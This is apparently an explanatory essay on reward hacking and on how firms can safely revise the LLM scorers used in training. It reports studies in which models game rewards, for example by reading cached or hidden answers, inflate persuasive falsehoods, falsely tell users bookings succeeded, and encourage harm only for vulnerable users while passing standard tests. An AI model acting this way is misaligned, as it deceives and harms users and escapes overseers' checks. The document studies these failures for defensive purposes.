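Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users trying to get work done will object, so each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

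That last claim is true, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of their examples it didn't. The examples also don't show users stopping the behaviour. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed programmers, but that couldn't affect training while Cursor was discarding those examples. A programmer who gets a reasonable-sounding question may just answer it. The evidence that Composer was asking too many questions came from a statistic over many conversations, which no individual user could see.

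Live use does remove some opportunities for cheating that exist only in simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and will then try tricks to earn a better reward. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* gives two examples from the training of a later version. On one task, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. On another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. A paying customer's project rarely contains a hidden answer. But in these cases, too, Cursor caught the behaviour with monitoring tools.

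How well user feedback catches a model's mistakes depends on what users can see and how soon. Users quickly notice code that crashes, but they are unlikely to notice a security flaw within the hour or so in which Cursor usually receives their feedback. Longer tasks let users judge a finished result, but that judgment provides little information about individual steps. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* notes that one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a written hint at the point of the mistake and trains the model, for that step only, towards what it would have done with the hint.

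Users who do notice a problem may also leave without reporting it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) finds that some people who feel manipulated by a flattering chatbot stop conversing with it and use it only for practical tasks. Their objections are then missing from the conversation data, as with the customers who cancel in the earlier example, though nobody has measured how large this effect is.

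### Moloch's Bargain

Companies rarely publish how training on sales affects their models' honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this with simulated audiences. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about real news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each of whom read two versions and chose which product to buy, candidate to support or post to like.

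El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate whichever version most of the audience preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learns to predict the audience's comments on the two versions. After training, GPT-4o checked 1,024 new outputs from each model for faults. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the time.

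| Task and model | Wins against the untrained version | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
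| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in social media posts increased too, but stayed below 2%. The rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all five kinds of fault.

The abstract makes these results sound larger. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the first figure means that a win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50%, and the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% figure raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

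Most of the increases are also small in absolute terms. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, it found misrepresentation in 1.8% to 2.5% of them, a wider spread than the supposed effect. Qwen's faulty social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much too large an increase to be chance. "Disinformation" here means only a number or other quantitative claim that the source doesn't contain. In one example, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

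The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. The main experiment used short biographies, including some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead gave only age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models won about as often or more often, but faults increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism still rose consistently, while election disinformation did not change on average.

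To test whether the gains carried over to people, El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to participants recruited online. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The result is less certain than the reported *p*-value of 0.00016 implies, because the 925 choices came from only 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions. It supports the claim that persuasion learned from simulated shoppers works on real readers, but it doesn't show that people preferred the false claims or would keep preferring a seller who made them.

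The simulation leaves out everything that happens after the choice. A real customer who buys a case described as silicone and receives a different material can return it and write a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated claims. The shopping experiments with hindsight feedback, described earlier, suggest that such penalties would matter a great deal as long as the buyer discovers the false claim, but voters and news readers often don't discover the false claims they encounter.

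Another weakness is that El and Zou compare the trained models only with untrained ones. Training a model on its own randomly chosen outputs might also make it less accurate, so including such a model in the comparison would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences. No outside team appears to have replicated the study. The closest evidence from a real market is Baidu's test of its advertising rewards, in which adding a reward for predicted purchases made the texts less reliable.

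### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Unlike El and Zou's models, which wrote the same message for everyone, a chatbot can adapt to the person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns when that person also grades it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users, who asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice on risky decisions or views on politics.

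In the booking task, the reservation software failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In the emotional-support task, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when a user wanted approval for them. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had started with ordinary safety training.

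Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of support users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that it learned this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

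Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will grade its reply. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't use a trick only on the annotators who fall for it. User feedback lacks this protection because the model gets information about its grader from the conversation.

Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. A random audit of real conversations would do better if the auditors could recognise manipulation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad case, they would need to read about 150 conversations if the model misbehaves with 2% of users, and about 4,300 if it misbehaves with 0.07%.

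Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the support task, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, and stopped the model from lying about reservations in the booking task. But the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

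Williams and colleagues used no real users and designed the feedback to reward harmful replies. Their experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if that minority rewards harmful replies. The pattern recurred in larger models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters. How often real users reward harmful replies is unknown. The accounts of GPT-4o do not show that ChatGPT learned to single out vulnerable people, since many ordinary users noticed its flattery.

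Later research gives some reason to expect more targeting from stronger models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes, not because they know less. It also describes a less obvious form of sycophancy, in which a model leaves out evidence against the user's view without ever openly agreeing with it. A test for praise or explicit agreement would miss this.

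### Comparing the cases

| Case | What training rewarded | What the reward missed | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-ups, alongside other signals | Flattery and support for bad ideas | Expert testers before launch, public complaints after it |
| Meta's characters, version 12 | Mainly annotators' preferences | Replies that the reward model overrated | A/B test, and a gap between two win rates |
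| Composer, broken tool calls | Users' responses, except in discarded examples | Tasks that the model had avoided | Not reported |
| Composer, needless questions | Quality of the edits it made | Edits it should have made | Monitoring of how often it edited |
| *Moloch's Bargain* | Simulated choices between two messages | Whether the claims were true | Separate checks by GPT-4o |
| Targeted manipulation | Simulated thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs | Harm that users approved of or couldn't see | Researchers' checks on training conversations |

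In every case where the source of the discovery is known, something other than the reward revealed the problem. Meta's A/B test is the only case in which the outcome the developers cared about revealed it, because version 12 was failing at the goal they had set. The other models were succeeding at what training rewarded, so people had to find their faults by looking or testing for something else, just as Meta's researchers discovered the "Sending Love" endings by reading replies rather than counting hearts.

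Noticing a fault also did not ensure that anyone acted on it. Cursor's engineers could change the reward as soon as they saw the editing rate fall. OpenAI's testers had evidence of the fault before launch, but nobody had decided in advance how much weight to give their doubts against a successful A/B test.

The live cases come from companies' own accounts and, for OpenAI, from journalists, so they cover only faults that someone found. Some faults probably last much longer than the ones reported. The sycophantic March version of GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for about a month when the April update replaced it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not publicly acknowledge that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic until the more extreme April version drew complaints.

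## Putting a revised scorer into use

A firm can't use a revised scorer's higher grades as a reason to approve it, since those grades come from the scorer under review. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, similarly argues that a revised program for checking a robot's updates isn't better because it accepts more of them. The firm also has to decide in advance what evidence could stop a release, as OpenAI promised to do after it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

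### The release procedure

Suppose the support firm wants to replace its judge's equal weights with the ones it fitted to outcomes, which include 38% for accuracy and 9% for brevity. It could proceed as follows.

1. State the intent in writing, with examples that would settle a dispute, such as whether a correct reply that the customer can't follow counts as good. Date the document, so that anyone can check later whether the intent changed before the scores did or afterwards.
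2. Fix the rules that outcomes may not change. For the support firm these are the duties, such as never promising a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Whoever proposes revisions, whether a person or a program, must not be able to edit this list.
3. Propose one revision, with a reason and a prediction. For example, long replies that solve the problem should gain, and short ones that omit a step should lose.
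4. Test the revision on outcomes that arrived after the data used for fitting, and on the anchor set. Set the pass marks first.
5. Have someone other than the optimiser approve it. This person reads replies whose grades changed, and can refuse a revision that has met every numerical target.
6. Freeze the new scorer for a set period, such as three months.
7. Keep the old version and have it grade a random sample of the same replies.

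The support firm can find some faults before it compares versions. *Veritas* (2026) describes basic tests for programs that check the work of AI agents. The program must pass a known correct solution, with or without a harmless extra step, fail an agent that does nothing, and give the same verdicts in three runs. The method also deletes one check at a time from the program to see whether any test case exposes the deletion. The firm could remove the refund rule from its judge's instructions and regrade the anchor set. If no grade changes, either the judge wasn't applying the rule or the anchor set has no case that depends on it.

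Such tests are easy to skip when a scorer seems to work. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes an LLM judge that decided whether a set of training data was diverse enough to use. Its developers had treated it as working because it always returned a score, but it was ignoring half its instructions.

The approval step can usefully follow *Learning to Compose* (2026), a study of robot manipulation in which the current version stays frozen while the developers test a candidate on tasks they have named in advance. Even if the candidate gains enough successes, an evaluator has to inspect its new successes and new failures before the candidate can replace the current version. For example, a net gain of eight tickets may consist of 20 that improved and 12 that got worse, and the 12 might all be billing disputes.

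The approver shouldn't rely only on evidence from the system under review. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), self-improving agents used their own checks to detect when a program had lost more than half of its original performance. The checks missed 52% of these failures in the video game Seaquest and 89% in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They missed none in Craftax, another game, but only eight failures occurred there.

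*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends that no component that can change should both propose a revision and judge it. The same people may run both steps, as long as the revision can't affect the evidence used to approve it. At the support firm, an engineer might fit the weights and run the tests, but a program that the optimiser can't edit should hold the anchor labels.

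A strict approval rule also rejects useful revisions. Luo and colleagues describe a simulation in which a very cautious rule accepted no updates and a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, accepting every update produced better learning than either rule. In another simulated study, though, accepting every revision made a robot agent worse within a few rounds, while requiring each revision to beat the current best version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%. There is more reason to be strict with scorers, because a bad one can damage every generator trained on it.

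The freeze has to last longer than the roughly two months the firm needs to detect a two-point change in closed tickets. Three months leaves some time to investigate. If the firm discovers a danger during the freeze, it can still add a duty immediately, but it should give the changed scorer a new version number. It should also ask the provider for a fixed version of the underlying model, because a model update can change how an LLM judge scores work even when the rubric stays the same.

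### Separating the change in scorer from the change in outputs

Suppose the firm releases a new scorer and a new generator in the same month. The old and new generators answer the same stored messages, and the old and new scorers each grade all the replies out of 100.

| Average score | Old scorer | New scorer | Effect of the new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| New outputs | 71 | 79 | +8 |
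| Effect of the new outputs | +1 | +3 | |

A dashboard that displays only the scorer in use would show a rise from 70 to 79. The new outputs account for one of those nine points when measured on the old scorer and three when measured on the new one. The change of scorer accounts for the rest. The formula in the opening section gives the first split, 1 + 8, but 3 + 6 is equally valid. The firm should report both splits and show a break in the chart on the day the scorer changed.

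The new outputs score three points higher than the old ones on the new scorer, but only one point higher on the old scorer. The two-point difference may reflect a real improvement that the old scorer missed. The generator may also have learned to exploit the new scorer, especially if the firm trained it on that scorer's grades. Or the new scorer may spread its grades more widely. If the standard deviation among the old outputs is 5 points on the old scorer and 15 on the new one, both gains are a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two scorers show the same relative improvement.

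The table doesn't show which of the first two explanations is right, so the firm needs evidence that doesn't come from either scorer. It could show auditors 200 pairs of old and new replies without saying which is which. If they prefer the new reply in 120 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate is about 53% to 67%, which suggests that the replies really did improve.

The firm also needs to know which scorer is better. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests grading one frozen set of outputs with both versions and comparing their scores with a protected reference. Suppose the anchor set has 500 replies, and the two versions disagree about whether to send 50 of them. The auditors' labels support the new version on 33 and the old one on 17. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the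 time. The approver should still read the 17 replies. If six of them contain false promises that the new version would let through, the firm should reject the revision.

Elmes, a system that writes questions and answers for teaching, includes a simpler version of this test (*Elmes*, 2026). It revises both its writing instructions and its grading criteria. After the first round, it freezes a few question–answer pairs and regrades them with later criteria, treating a large change in their scores as possible drift. It keeps the names and weights of the criteria fixed and changes only their descriptions and scoring examples. If a later version performs worse, Elmes returns to the version with the highest average score. This is risky because more lenient descriptions also raise the average. Regrading the frozen pairs can show that grades have changed, but not whether the new grades are right.

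These tests all use existing replies. A scorer can grade those well and still train a generator toward the wrong behavior, as Meta's love score did. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore recommends comparing the systems produced under the old and new checkers on a common outside test. The support firm could train two copies of its generator, one on each scorer, and have auditors compare their replies.

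### A faulty success checker

A robotics experiment shows how much damage an untested scorer can do. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that write control programs for robots. In one part of the study, simulated robots practised without instructions or an outside judge, so each agent had to build its own way of detecting success.

One agent wrote a checker for whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It calibrated the checker on 16 attempts, only three of which had failed. Nothing had moved in those three, so a checker could have separated them from the successes just by looking for movement. Even if the three failures had been typical, catching all of them would still have been compatible with missing up to 63% of failures overall.

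The checker later declared 699 attempts successful and was wrong about 91% of them. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of such checkers, calls this error a *phantom success* and the opposite error, where a checker rejects a completed task, a *silent failure*. In the SEAR run, the agent used the checker to decide when to stop, so phantom successes ended 637 attempts without another try at grasping the object. The agent then saved the checker's verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session.

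The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without this checker. Wang and colleagues warn that identical setups can produce very different results (two other runs differed by 20.9 points). The checker may therefore not explain the whole gap, but the 91% error rate doesn't depend on that comparison.

Testing the checker on more of the same data might not have helped. Luo and colleagues point out that it is circular to test a revised evaluator only on outcomes or labels it helped select. This is the selective-labels problem again. If the support judge blocks every reply containing only a link, its log has no outcomes for those replies, so it can't be used to find out that a new judge is wrong to block them too. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that such circular testing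 can reinforce an evaluator's blind spots from one round to the next.

A system can also choose the cases on which people judge it. On a real robot, SEAR's agents had to reset the scene between attempts, and practice ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that target, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded on all ten scenes set up by a human operator, and two succeeded on only four. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of one agent's 64 practice scenes required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10.

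Luo and colleagues recommend a *protected success evaluation*, a source of judgments that the candidate can't rewrite and that can reveal the relevant failures. For the support firm, this means an anchor set that includes drafts the judge blocked, labeled by auditors who haven't seen the judge's grades. The protection also needs checking, because some agents in SEAR's main experiments got around a separate judge with hidden test scenes, for example by reading the shapes of objects from stored files.

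### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its evaluators while it improves the agents they grade. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do, and from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change helps.

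The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains agents that do a task, such as coding or writing papers, and evaluators that grade that kind of work. Another agent, the *meta-agent*, edits the code and prompts to create new workspaces, while the underlying language models stay the same.

The search is divided into *epochs*. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent's work, so all the grades follow the same standard. Meanwhile, the meta-agent develops rival evaluators, which the system tests on an anchor set, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions. In the main experiments, each opportunity to replace the evaluator comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before.

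A rival replaces the current evaluator only if its anchor result is strictly better. To avoid promoting a rival that did well by chance, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy. Each estimate is the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), where *s* is the number of right answers and *f* the number of wrong ones. If the current evaluator has 80 right answers out of 100, its estimate is about 0.73. A rival with nine out of ten has a higher raw accuracy, but its estimate is only 0.64, so it needs more right answers before it can take over.

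With exact anchor scores, each replacement would raise accuracy on the anchor set. Iacob and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for estimates. If every estimate is within η of the true anchor score, then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η,

where *Q* is the true anchor score. With errors of up to three points, a replacement could therefore be as much as six points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

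After replacing an evaluator, the system erases every grade that depended on it. It keeps the agents' work and any results from ordinary software tests, and regrades old work only when the search returns to it. In a version that didn't erase the old grades, agents' rankings barely changed after a replacement, and the system eventually stopped replacing evaluators. The support firm should keep old grades in its log for comparison, but leave them out of any average used to rank current generators.

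The last mechanism counters leniency. In some experiments, after an evaluator is replaced, the system collects outputs that the old evaluator had accepted and gives rival evaluators credit for rejecting them. This credit makes up a quarter of a rival's score, with half based on accuracy on good anchor cases and the remaining quarter on accuracy on bad ones. The method assumes that the old evaluator was wrong to accept these outputs, but some may have been good. A support firm should therefore use only accepted replies that auditors have confirmed were wrong.

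### Results and the limits of the anchor

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. The table shows the best agents from each search.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (DeepSWE) | Tasks solved, of 28 | 21 (75.0%) | 23 (82.1%) |
| Coding (Polyglot) | Tasks solved, of 166 | 116 (69.9%) | 119 (71.7%) |
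| Writing papers | Acceptance by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing proofs | Average grade out of 7 from three automated graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The two coding gains were two tasks and three tasks, which could be due to chance. The gain in paper writing was much larger, and most of it remained when both searches had about the same budget (38.8% acceptance). But no human read the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the system itself. The search that produced the best proof writer used about four times as many tokens as the baseline's search. Without the system's own grader on the panel, that proof writer scored 4.03, ahead of the baseline's 3.60 but about the same as an existing system designed by people (4.08).

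There is clearer evidence that a fixed evaluator can stop being useful. In a separate test, Iacob and colleagues kept the paper reviewer fixed, and it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's papers used to guide the search. The reviewer from the main fixed-evaluator search also accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After training against the pool of accepted papers, the new system's reviewer accepted both at similar rates, around 30%. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer. Similar acceptance rates indicate fairness only if the two sets of papers are equally good, and nobody checked whether they were.

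The DeepSWE experiment also shows that a better anchor result can mean very little. The code reviewer's cautious anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over its first three replacements, as the rule required. Yet every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all the code changes it saw, including at least 80% of those that failed the tests. The last reviewer had an anchor score of 0.48. The results below cover changes that both it and an earlier reviewer judged.

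| | Earlier reviewers | Last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that passed the tests | 89% | 47% |
| Accepted changes that failed | 85% | 19% |
| Net detection rate | 0.04 | 0.28 |

The system found its best coding agent before this last reviewer took over, so the reviewers' verdicts can explain little of that agent's advantage. Some of the advantage may come from chance or from edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared. Before the support firm trains anything on a new scorer, the scorer should both beat the old one and reach a minimum standard, such as a net detection rate of 0.5.

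Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits what the evaluators can learn. The evaluators can drift if the anchor is poor, and even a good anchor, which keeps them accurate, confines them to the standard of good work it encodes. If every short reply in a support anchor set is labeled incomplete, the replacement rule will keep choosing judges that make the same mistake.

### When anchors age

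A fixed anchor set can eventually do harm. If a firm cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a scorer that matches the old labels will reward wrong answers. But if the scorer's developers could change the set whenever they disagreed with its labels, the firm would lose the protection the set provides. The firm needs rules for changing the set, and they should depend on the reason for the change.

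| What has changed | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A shorter refund period | Correct the affected labels and regrade with both scorer versions |
| Outputs | The new generator includes step-by-step instructions | Add recent replies, including blocked drafts |
| Independence | The optimiser has tried 20 revisions on the same cases | Move those cases to the training data and label new ones |
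| Intent | The firm now wants replies to teach customers to help themselves | Approve the new intent in writing, then relabel and start a new series |

The third problem can arise even if nobody leaks the labels. Suppose 20 revisions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the firm tests each on 500 anchor replies. If their errors are independent, the top-scoring revision will appear about 3.3 points more accurate than it is. In practice the errors overlap because every revision grades the same replies, so the exaggeration will usually be smaller. The firm should still hold back part of the anchor set and use it only once, on the revision it intends to release.

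The rest of the set can change gradually. Each quarter, the firm could draw 100 recent drafts at random and have two auditors label them without seeing the scorer's grades or each other's labels. If the auditors disagree, a third person decides and records why. The firm would then retire 100 old cases because of their age or outdated facts, never because the scorer gets them wrong. It should also check surprising labels against the original ticket, since an optimiser will fit a wrong label as readily as a right one, as in Wahi's case of the missing tax clauses.

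Before the firm retires the old cases, it should test the current and previous scorers on both the old and new ones. Suppose the current scorer matches 84% of the old labels and 78% of the new, while the previous scorer matches 80% and 77%. Both do worse on the new cases, so those are probably harder. The current scorer leads by four points on the old cases but only one on the new, which may mean that part of its improvement applied only to the old set. With 100 new cases, this difference could easily be chance, but the same pattern over several quarters would be a reason to doubt the revisions.

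Luo and colleagues suggest a similar cycle for robots: freezing the evaluator during an update, testing it against current outcomes, refreshing it when behaviour changes, and relabelling stored data to match. Relabelling matters at the support firm too, because a generator trained on a mixture of grades from two scorers learns from conflicting grades for the same kind of reply.

### Drift or a better understanding of the intent

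A revised scorer is supposed to give some different grades from the old one, so differences alone aren't a sign of drift. The firm has to look at where the grades differ and who supports the new ones.

| Evidence | Suggests a better understanding | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | Someone can explain it from the written intent | The only reason is a better fit to outcomes |
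| Replies with changed grades | Auditors who don't know which version is which prefer the new grades | They prefer the old grades |
| Other measures | Audits and renewals improve as well | Only the outcome used for fitting improves |
| Planted false promises | The judge still blocks them | More get through |
| Several revisions in a row | Changes become smaller or follow a known event | Grades keep moving the same way, for example towards warmth |

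No single row is decisive. A scorer may fit outcomes better for a good reason that nobody has yet put into words, and auditors can share the old rubric's mistakes. If the evidence conflicts, the firm can run the revision alongside the old scorer, without acting on the revision's grades, until later outcomes arrive. Auditors are also subject to criteria drift, so they should regrade some earlier replies before the firm relies on their preference for the new grades.

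Slow drift is easy to miss when the firm compares each scorer only with the one before it. Suppose the share of false promises that the judge catches falls by one percentage point with each revision. A loss that small is within the margin of error of most audits, but after eight revisions it adds up to eight points. The firm should therefore keep its first approved scorer as well as the latest one, and compare every candidate with both.

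### When to revert

The firm should set its conditions for reverting before the release, when nobody has an improvement to defend. For the support judge, they could be these:

- If the new judge passes a reply that breaks a duty, and the old judge would have blocked it, the firm reverts that day.
- If the new judge agrees with auditors less often than the old one on a random sample of live drafts, by more than chance would explain, the firm reverts at the next weekly review.
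- If more tickets stay closed but audits find more false statements, the firm reverts and reconsiders the outcome it fitted the judge to.
- If average grades rise for two months while neither outcomes nor audits improve, the firm stops training on the judge and looks for over-optimisation.
- If the judge's grades on the anchor set change although nobody has edited it, the firm suspends it until it knows whether the provider has changed the model.

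Statistical conditions need a strict threshold if the firm checks them often. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 49% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 13 weeks, if the weeks are independent. Lowering the rate to 0.4% a week reduces that chance to about 5%. The first condition should have no such allowance, because one confirmed breach is enough.

Luo and colleagues recommend reverting to a full set of versions that worked together, rather than reinstalling only the old judge. At the support firm, that set includes the judge's instructions and model, its calibration map, the cut-off for sending replies and any generator trained on its grades. The firm should store facts such as the refund period separately, so that restoring old weights doesn't also restore an outdated policy.

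The firm should also mark every grade from the withdrawn judge so that nobody trains the next version on them. Restoring the software doesn't correct replies that customers have already received. If the withdrawn judge approved replies that made false promises about refunds, the firm has to find those tickets in its log and write to the customers.
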